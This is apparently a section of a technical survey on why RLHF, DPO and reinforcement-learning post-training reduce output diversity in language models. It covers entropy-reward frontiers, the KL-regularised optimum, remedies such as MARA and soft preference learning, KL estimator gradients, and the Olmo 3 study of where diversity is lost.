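The close fit doesn't prove that better performance requires lower entropy, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will trace some curve. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov method also departs from the pattern. It applies a KL penalty only to the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to their code in that training library, reports entropy more than ten times as high as under ordinary GRPO once GRPO's had levelled off. KL-Cov also scored higher on seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging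 52.2 against 45.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model and 40.6 against 38.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The equation therefore describes training in which nobody intervenes to keep entropy up.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to this view in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and added an entropy bonus that applied only while entropy was below its level before training. Entropy dipped and then stayed near that level, yet accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for instruction following. If better performance always required lower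 entropy, all of these correlations should have been strongly negative.

Other researchers dispute when models trade entropy for performance, or whether the link is causal. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that early gains came with falling entropy on wrong answers, while later gains depended on reinforcing tokens the model was still uncertain about. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers improved performance by minimising entropy, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance.

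These results are consistent with a reward–entropy frontier. A model that often gets answers wrong is well inside the frontier, so it can improve without losing entropy by replacing varied wrong answers with varied right ones. But the results count against using Cui and colleagues' curve to estimate where the frontier is.

### How much the argument shows

Entropy treats differently worded texts as distinct even when they mean the same thing. Suppose a model summarises a post from four angles, with two equally likely wordings for each, and the reward favours one wording of each pair. Tuning could then halve the effective number of summaries from eight to four while leaving all four angles equally common. Much of the loss that the argument predicts could be harmless in this way. Entropy could also understate the loss if the reward favours one angle but leaves many wordings of it.

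High entropy may also reflect bad outputs. In one reasoning experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a training method sharply raised token entropy after step 150, but accuracy levelled off or fell because the extra variety was in invalid answers. Low entropy doesn't guarantee quality either. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate sentences from GPT-2. Ratings rose with the probability the model gave a sentence, but fell for the most probable sentences, which often just repeated the prompt.

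A model can spread probability across equally good outputs without lowering quality. If the second-best summary in the example had a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the model at β = 0.01 would write the two best summaries equally often, with the maximum mean reward and an effective number of 2. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) applies this idea by defining quality as the total probability that a model gives to good outputs. Under this definition, a model can raise both quality and entropy by moving probability from common bad outputs to good ones that it rarely writes. Quality and entropy conflict only when all the good outputs are equally likely, because any further entropy would have to come from bad ones.

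How much diversity must be lost depends on whether the difference between a reward of 1.0 and one of 0.9 matters to readers. In summarisation, such a difference may often not matter, since human annotators agree on only about 70% of pairs of Reddit summaries. But a reward model gives nearly every summary a slightly different score, and RLHF trains the language model as if those differences were real.

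Present models also aren't necessarily on the frontier. A model that wrote the worst of the four summaries 85% of the time and each of the others 5% would have an effective number of 1.80 and a mean reward of 0.12. A model on the frontier with almost the same entropy would have a mean reward of 0.97. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) used samples from the untuned model to estimate the highest possible reward at each KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to this limit, but PPO and GRPO fell short.

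This fits what Kirk and colleagues suspect: there is a real frontier between quality and diversity, and current methods fall short of it. In their test of the KL penalty, some models beat others on both measures, so the models that did worse on both can't have been on the frontier.

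## The view that the training objective causes the loss

Even if raising quality always reduces diversity somewhat, RLHF and DPO may reduce it far more than necessary. Several recent papers attribute this excess loss to the objective itself. They analyse its exact solution, a perfectly trained model that produces each output $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, to see how varied its outputs would be. If they would hardly vary, better optimisation only brings a real model closer to that narrow distribution.

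### The shape of the target

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two outputs at a time, so that the rescaling constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio at every value of β. If the SFT model writes one of two equally good summaries 15 times as often as the other, the ideal tuned model does too, and lowering β doesn't change that. This explains why tuning wouldn't restore variety that the SFT model lacks, but not why variety would be lost, since the ratio stays the same.

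Unequal rewards do cause a loss. For two outputs with the same reference probability, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the relative probability of the better one by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, this factor is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. The model would in effect never write the worse output, even though it is nearly as good.

At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for their main RLHF model, the same gap gives a factor of only $e^2$, or about 7.4. If these were the only two summaries, the weaker one would still appear 12% of the time. But β means little by itself, because the formula depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the same pair would have a gap of 1, and the factor would be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

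When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the gap between two summaries' scores predicts the share of annotators who will choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.1 predicts 52.5%, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%. If Kirk and colleagues left their scores on this scale, their objective allowed near-ties but almost ruled out a summary that 27% of annotators would have chosen.

When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the ideal model favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output has a reward of 0.75, and an output about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model has a reward of 1. The ideal model produces them equally often at β ≈ 0.13. It favours the common output at higher values of β and the higher-reward output at lower values, so both remain frequent only within a limited range.

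*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the penalty leaves every output with a non-zero probability, provided the reference model gives it one. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out mode collapse, because a non-zero probability can be as small as one in $10^{43}$.

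The final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or the same reward for every correct answer, the target tends to concentrate on a single region of high reward.

### Adjusting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the exact solution gives all good outputs the same probability. It works on each batch of outputs during training:

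1. The model writes a batch of outputs, and the reward function scores them.
2. A threshold τ marks the good ones. Developers can fix τ in advance or set it at a high percentile of the batch's rewards.
3. Among the good outputs, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$.
4. Each good output $y$ receives the new reward $r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. The other outputs keep their old rewards.
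5. Reinforcement learning continues as usual with these rewards.

If the two equally good summaries with a reference ratio of 15 to 1 each have a reward of 1, and β is 0.05, the common one is the anchor and keeps its reward, while the rare one gets 1 + 0.05 × log 15, or about 1.135. In the exact solution, the extra 0.135 multiplies the rare summary's probability by 15, which cancels the reference model's bias. MARA also removes any differences in reward above the threshold τ, so choosing τ means deciding which differences in quality don't matter.

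In the first test, the small Qwen2.5-3B model had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and received a reward for either answer if it was in the right format. With ordinary training across a range of β values, all but one run produced a model that wrote only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced models that wrote both numbers about equally often and formatted their answers just as reliably.

This result supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the exact solution keeps the untuned model's ratio between them. A complete collapse must therefore come from either a very lopsided starting ratio or imperfect training. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untuned model already favoured, and the exact solution can't explain any that settled on 2.

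The second test is closer to ordinary preference tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then scored its answers to creative questions. RLOO, one of the baselines, is a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The figures come from the preprint, and the last column counts functionally different answers.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
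|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |

MARA scored higher than both baselines on the second reward model and on varied wording (EAD). It had the lowest embedding diversity in the table, and its lead in distinct answers was about one standard error. A version with a different KL penalty reached 4.62 distinct answers but only matched GRPO on embedding diversity. These scores support the 2026 abstract's claim of improved diversity for language models more for wording than for meaning. Ordinary training also raised EAD here, so the test doesn't reproduce the loss of varied wording seen in summarisation.

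In drug discovery, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than an established method, but it did not consistently improve measures of how much the molecules differed in structure.

MARA also depends on a reliable reward model. Its bonus grows as the reference probability falls, so a strange text that the reward model mistakenly scored above the threshold would receive a larger bonus than a natural one.

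### Majority preferences

The same formula predicts what happens when people disagree. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, a perfect reward model learns a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For two outputs with equal reference probabilities, the exact solution then has the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this result to argue that the KL penalty makes tuned models overstate majority preferences. It puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal model would write the majority's choice.

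| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to wording. They say the ideal model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when a rater has no strong preference between them. At β = 0.1, this follows from their formula only if the preference is clear enough. A 51–49 split would become 60–40, and a tie would leave the reference model's ratio unchanged.

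Whether the amplification is harmful depends on why raters disagree. On a political question where 80% of people hold one view, a model that almost never expresses the other misrepresents the population. But suppose one summary is better and each rater has an 80% chance of noticing. A model that matched the raters would write the worse summary 20% of the time, while one that amplified the majority would almost always write the better one. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed on 37% of pairs in the dialogue data they used, HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement may be random error.

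### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, soft preference learning, starts from the fact that a KL divergence is the difference between two quantities. One is the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high when the tuned model writes things that the reference model finds improbable. The other is the tuned model's own entropy $H(\pi)$. The usual penalty weights both by β. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

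$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The exact solution is now proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. Setting α = β recovers RLHF or DPO. A larger α acts like a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to complete texts. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, which adds a chance of error at every step. Flattening the distribution over complete texts keeps their ranking by probability, so a text with a nonsense word stays less likely than the same text without it.

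In the paper's story examples, Mistral-7B-Instruct kept naming its fictional doctor Amelia after DPO. With ordinary temperature sampling at 1.4, the details varied more, but one of the two printed stories breaks down into fragments of computer code. With soft preference learning at $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the name, gender and family relationship varied, and the text was much less damaged.

Slocum and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. In all nine plots, soft preference learning gave a better tradeoff than DPO with a raised temperature. In six, it also beat DPO combined with top-k, top-p and a related sampling method. Quality still fell as diversity rose, so separating the two terms improved the tradeoff without removing it. The best results came from values of α between β and 1.

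The extra variety also helped on difficult mathematics. DPO was best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, soft preference learning outperformed it by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. Soft preference learning needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. It also brought the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closer to its accuracy, after DPO had widened the gap. All these tests used models with 7 billion parameters, and none involved summarisation.

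### Matching preferences exactly

In the table of raters' splits, β = 1 left every split unchanged only because the two outputs started with equal reference probabilities. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those probabilities differ. At β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the raters' preference by the reference model's. Suppose that raters split 60–40 in favour of coffee over tea. The tuned model will choose coffee 93% of the time if the reference model favours coffee 90–10, but only 14% of the time if the reference model favours tea 90–10.

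When the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability, the tuned model will too, almost regardless of which response people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, and stopping training early only reduces it, because the training objective itself is biased.

Their solution is to look for a penalty whose exact solution reproduces the reward model's preferences, with each output's probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. They write the objective as the average of $r(y) + R(\pi(y))$ and solve for the unknown function $R$. At the maximum, each output must satisfy

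$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$$

If the probabilities match preferences, $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this in and solving the equation gives $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the solution. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy, so the objective becomes reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy and no reference model. This is Slocum and colleagues' objective with α = 1 and β = 0.

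Without a reference model, however, nothing keeps the output readable. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way and obtained text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so a value in the thousands means near-random text. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 5.48 under standard RLHF to 7.15 without the reference model.

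The likely cause is the number of possible texts. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and most sequences of them are nonsense. If a sensible response has a reward 10 points higher than a nonsensical one, the target makes it about 22,000 times as likely. That isn't enough when nonsensical responses outnumber sensible ones by a far larger factor. The reward model may also score nonsense inaccurately, since its training data contains little of it.

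Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and the standard KL penalty to the rest. With a middling threshold and β = 1, this version reduced the divergence between Llama-2-7B and the reward model's preferences on pairs of sampled responses from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

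Better matching did not clearly increase diversity. For Llama-2-7B, the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These values are so small that they are probably per-token averages, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the entropy of whole responses may have risen. The paper's main measure also uses the reward model as the standard, so it can show whether the method achieved its aim but not whether readers would see more variety.

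### Texts and ideas

MARA and preference matching have the same problem, because both balance the probabilities of individual texts. Suppose a model recommends tea in one fixed sentence 10% of the time, and coffee in 1,000 different sentences, each 0.09% of the time. The tea sentence is 111 times as likely as any one coffee sentence, so the model looks strongly biased towards tea when two texts are compared, although it recommends coffee nine times in ten.

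If every sentence has the same high reward, the target of both methods is to make all 1,001 equally likely, and the model would then recommend coffee 99.9% of the time. Making texts equally likely can therefore narrow the range of ideas. This difference between texts and ideas also weakens part of the evidence for preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues found that when they sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability. They suggest that differences in length may explain this, since a text's probability shrinks with every token added. If so, we should expect extreme ratios between the probabilities of texts even from a model with a balanced range of views.

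Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, count outcomes instead of texts, so that all routes to the same final answer belong together. They place the fault in a different part of the objective, the maximisation of average reward, which weights each outcome by how often the model already produces it. In a simplified model of training, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

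$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the model is wrong the rest of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers have $a = 0.4$, but the common one receives a push of 0.16 and the rare one 0.08. The common answer pulls further ahead despite being no better. The pull weakens as wrong answers disappear, because $a$ then approaches zero for both.

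Sinha and colleagues say that this result holds regardless of any KL penalty, but they derive it without one. With a KL penalty, the exact solution keeps equally good answers in their original ratio. The theorem better explains how training can overshoot that solution, as it may have done when Khalifa and colleagues' PPO model wrote the same two sentences 80% of the time.

Their correction divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's frequency in the current group of samples. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, the share of valid answers that the model found was higher than with ordinary GRPO, rising from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% for logical programs.

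The method works only when outcomes recur. Sixteen summaries of a post will usually all differ, in which case each has a frequency of one in sixteen and the correction changes nothing. Someone would first have to decide which summaries count as the same. Sinha and colleagues also note that their correction doesn't apply directly to PPO with a learned value network.

### The conflict with Kirk's KL sweep

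Kirk and colleagues trained RLHF models at four values of β, which provides a test of the theory on summarisation. The exact solution predicts the following advantages for the better of two summaries with equal reference probabilities:

| β | Reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22,000 times as likely | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 485 million |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
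| 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The ideal model should therefore have been very narrow at β = 0.01 and much closer to the SFT model at β = 1.0, but per-input diversity fell as β rose.

In theory, diversity can fall over part of the range as β increases. If the reward favours outputs that the reference model rarely writes, a moderate β can mix those outputs with the reference model's usual ones, producing a more varied model than a very low or very high β would. But diversity can't keep falling, because the exact solution approaches the more diverse SFT model as β grows.

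The size of the KL penalty is also evidence against this view. A model that keeps writing similar summaries must be far from an SFT model that rarely repeats itself. At β = 1.0, each unit of KL divergence from the SFT model subtracts one point of reward, and the SFT model itself incurs no penalty. Unless training raised the reward by at least as much as the divergence, the trained model scored lower on its own objective than the SFT model. The formula for the optimum can't explain that result, so the cause is probably the optimisation.

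The formula's prediction does hold in *SuperHF* and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In SuperHF's sweep, starting from an instruction-tuned model also widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied outputs. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the starting model as well as the scale of the reward.

Two known effects could make a real model's outputs less varied than the exact solution, but neither explains why Kirk and colleagues found more collapse under a stronger penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that can't represent the exact solution. When the penalty weight β is small, a model that repeats a few safe outputs scores better than a varied model that sometimes makes mistakes. This effect would cause the most collapse under a weak penalty.

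The other effect arises because the model uses the same weights for all inputs. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when training made a model's answers to solved questions less varied, its answers to unsolved questions became less varied too. The exact solution treats each input separately, so it omits this effect. In summarisation, a strong preference for one kind of summary on some posts could reduce variety on others, but there is no obvious reason a stronger penalty would make this worse.

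### How training software estimates the penalty

Nobody can sum over every possible summary to calculate the KL divergence, so training software estimates it from the summaries the model happens to write. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two common estimates. For a sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. Then

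$$K_1 = -\log \rho \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both estimators give the right divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and a correct estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient. The gradient depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF usually does, or adds it directly to the loss, a method GRPO popularised.

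| Estimate | Position | Gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss is the most surprising case. Its expected gradient is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the model's own samples, which is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Raising β therefore adds noise without holding the model near the reference. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics this way, it became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at three of the four β values they tried.

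A penalty that adds noise without restraining the model could lower both quality and diversity, much as in Kirk and colleagues' sweep. However, PPO-based RLHF normally uses the K1 estimate in the reward, the only combination of estimate and placement that gives a correct gradient. If Kirk and colleagues followed that convention, the choice of estimate can't be the main explanation. Shah and colleagues' results show that incorrect gradients can destabilise training. They don't show how such errors affect summaries, because the study measured accuracy on reasoning problems, not diversity.

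Some error can remain in the gradient even with K1 in the reward. PPO usually makes several updates from one batch, so the later updates learn from summaries written by a slightly older version of the model. None of the four combinations then has an exactly correct gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight old samples to correct the error. Because β multiplies the penalty, it also multiplies any error in the penalty's gradient.

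Two further explanations are conjectures. The first is that noise in the K1 estimate overwhelmed the reward. The estimate for a single summary can be far from the average, and raising β from 0.05 to 1.0 makes its contribution 20 times as large while the reward stays the same. A learning rate that worked at β = 0.05 could then be too high, and large, noisy updates might push the model into a narrow set of summaries.

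The second explanation builds on the two parts of the penalty that Slocum and colleagues separate. A model can reduce its KL divergence by spreading its probability more widely, or by moving towards summaries that are very likely under the SFT model. PPO learns only from summaries that the model samples. Once the model produces a narrow range of summaries, it seldom samples the alternatives it would need to spread out, but it can still learn to favour those of its summaries that are most likely under the SFT model. A stronger penalty might therefore make the summaries blander and more uniform, which would also fit the drop in quality.

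Recording the KL divergence, entropy and reward throughout each run would help distinguish these explanations. The divergence a model reaches is more informative than the β its developers choose. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models set a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it.

Changing the optimiser would be a more direct test. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another KL-penalised method on TL;DR at a range of penalty strengths, starting from the same kind of 1-billion-parameter SFT model. Adding diversity scores to such a comparison could show whether the problem is specific to PPO. If a stronger penalty restored diversity under the second method but not under PPO, PPO's optimisation would be at fault. If diversity fell under both, researchers would first need to check the shared parts of the set-up,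 such as the reward model and the diversity measures.

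## The view that the training data cause the loss

Models tuned with the same method can keep most of their diversity or very little of it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote far more uniform news summaries after SFT on a stronger model's summaries than after SFT on human-written ones. Some researchers conclude that the training data are the main cause of the loss. In their view, tuned models write similar outputs because the examples they imitate are similar, or because the people who compare outputs tend to choose the more familiar one.

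### Three ways to train Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, published in April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues tested this view by comparing 13 published versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training. One is the base model, and the other twelve were developed from it through three lines of training that used different data.

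In the Think line, the model learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. It was first trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty. The rewards were based on things software can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

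In the Instruct line, the model answers directly. Its SFT started from the Think model after that model's SFT, not from the base model. The roughly 2.2 million examples contained no reasoning and came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO used about 260,000 pairs, with prompts from the same pool as in the Think line and some longer conversations added. Both lines used the same reinforcement learning method.

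The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The rewards were for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. They removed any written reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only final answers. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

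| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The 38% loss for Instruct is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The Think data first cut diversity by 62%, and the broader Instruct data then restored 24 percentage points. After the second round, the model was more diverse than the Think model on 13 of the 15 tasks. This is the study's best evidence that the data matter, because SFT lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another.

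Instruct lost 23 points under DPO, while Think lost only 4. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs have narrowed, the chosen and rejected outputs are both close to what it already writes, so DPO changes little. Reinforcement learning also had uneven effects on GSM8K, the school-level mathematics questions, where Instruct lost 37 points and Think lost almost none.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but gained little quality on most tasks. Its models answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred stories from the Instruct and Think lines 97% of the time.

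The loss of diversity was in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's very low EAD suggests that it often repeated itself within a story, so much of the increase may come from removing that repetition.

### Summaries of posts and news articles

The three summarisation tasks were TL;DR, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Each cell in the table gives embedding diversity, then the win rate against the human-written summary with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The RL-Zero row shows the range over its six models.

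| Model | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.35, 26% | 0.28, 48% | 0.45, 27% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.17, 32% | 0.08, 97% | 0.09, 96% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.16, 28% | 0.06, 92% | 0.06, 91% |
| Think, final | 0.16, 38% | 0.09, 98% | 0.09, 96% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.27, 72% | 0.22, 20% | 0.28, 52% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.20, 70% | 0.08, 95% | 0.08, 94% |
| Instruct, final | 0.21, 78% | 0.07, 95% | 0.08, 95% |
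| RL-Zero | 0.31–0.34, 33–44% | 0.18–0.21, 42–61% | 0.40–0.44, 37–44% |

XSum lost more diversity than any other task in the study, about 80% in both the Think and Instruct lines.

On the two news datasets, the big drop in diversity came at the stage where the model became good at the task. For Think, both changes happened during SFT. After SFT, Instruct wrote varied but poor summaries, and on CNN/DailyMail its win rate of 20% was well below the base model's. DPO then raised the win rate to 95% and cut diversity by about two thirds. Every model that won more than 90% of comparisons had an embedding diversity between 0.06 and 0.09, whichever line it belonged to. When each line lost its diversity may therefore depend less on the number of teachers than on when the model learned to write the kind of news summary that the judge prefers.

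The Reddit results fit the data explanation better. The final Instruct model scored higher than the final Think model on both quality and diversity, so Think's lower diversity did not come with higher quality. Quality and diversity also sometimes moved in the same direction. In the Think line, DPO lowered both on all three datasets, and reinforcement learning then raised both.

These numbers are hard to compare with those from earlier experiments because of the length of the outputs. The 13 models averaged 283 words per output for TL;DR posts, while the human-written summaries have fewer than 50 tokens. Some outputs probably contained more than a summary, which could affect both the diversity scores and the judge's choices.

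### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied without losing anything useful. To estimate how much of the loss was of this kind, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that software can check. They measured the embedding diversity of all 16 outputs, $D_a$, and of the correct ones only, $D_c$. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

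$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, $D_a$ was 0.093 for the final Instruct model and 0.411 for the base model. For correct programs alone, the scores were 0.091 and 0.123. The difference between the models among correct programs (0.032) was therefore about 10% of the difference among all programs (0.318). Most of the base model's variety on this task came from incorrect programs.

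The paper gives the following shares:

| Task | Loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. The scores the paper lists for the final models work out at over 90% for IFEval and over 60% for MBPP. The method may also understate narrowing because it requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's $D_c$ comes only from problems it could solve. These are probably easier and have fewer distinct solutions. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model's first attempt succeeded less than 2% of the time.

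The result also depends on how diversity is measured. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, diversity fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model.

Variety among correct answers has practical value. The final Think model, with its written reasoning turned off, solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

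Nobody has made this split for summarisation, because summaries have no answer key. It is therefore unknown how much of the loss of diversity on TL;DR or XSum came from dropping bad summaries. One could get a rough estimate by measuring diversity only among summaries that a judge prefers to the human-written one.

### Turning off the written reasoning

Think models might give similar answers because they reason first, and the reasoning leads to a single answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section into the reply, so that the model had to answer at once. On mathematics and code, diversity stayed about the same or fell, and accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They concluded that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that switching a Think model to direct answers cannot reverse it.

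Their own summarisation scores don't support so broad a conclusion. These are the results for the final Think model:

| Dataset | Diversity with reasoning | Diversity without | Win rate with reasoning | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.09 | 0.22 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Diversity rose substantially on all three datasets, and at least doubled on two of them. The same happened to the Think models at the earlier stages. Much of this extra variety may be worthless, since win rates fell a long way and EAD also fell, which could mean that the model was repeating itself. The intervention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The test therefore can't show whether written reasoning limits the variety of good summaries.

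### Did the study isolate the data?

The study has no pair of models that differ only in their data. Instruct's SFT examples came from more sources than Think's, but they also covered different tasks and contained no reasoning, and Instruct started from a different model. Any of these differences could have helped restore diversity in the second round of SFT. Some of the diversity measured after that round came from poor outputs, as the CNN/DailyMail win rate shows.

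The Think and Instruct lines took different paths but finished with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls but may not determine its final level. They suspect that raising that level would require changing the algorithm, such as by using a different divergence penalty or an entropy constraint. On this reading, the training objective and the data are both responsible for the loss.

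The common endpoint is weak evidence about the objective, though. Both final models descend from the same Think model after SFT, so Instruct may have inherited some of its narrowness from that model. Their DPO data drew on the same pool of prompts, and both models finished with similar reinforcement learning. Similar data could explain why they ended up alike. RL-Zero doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out the SFT and DPO methods along with their data, and its models are much weaker.

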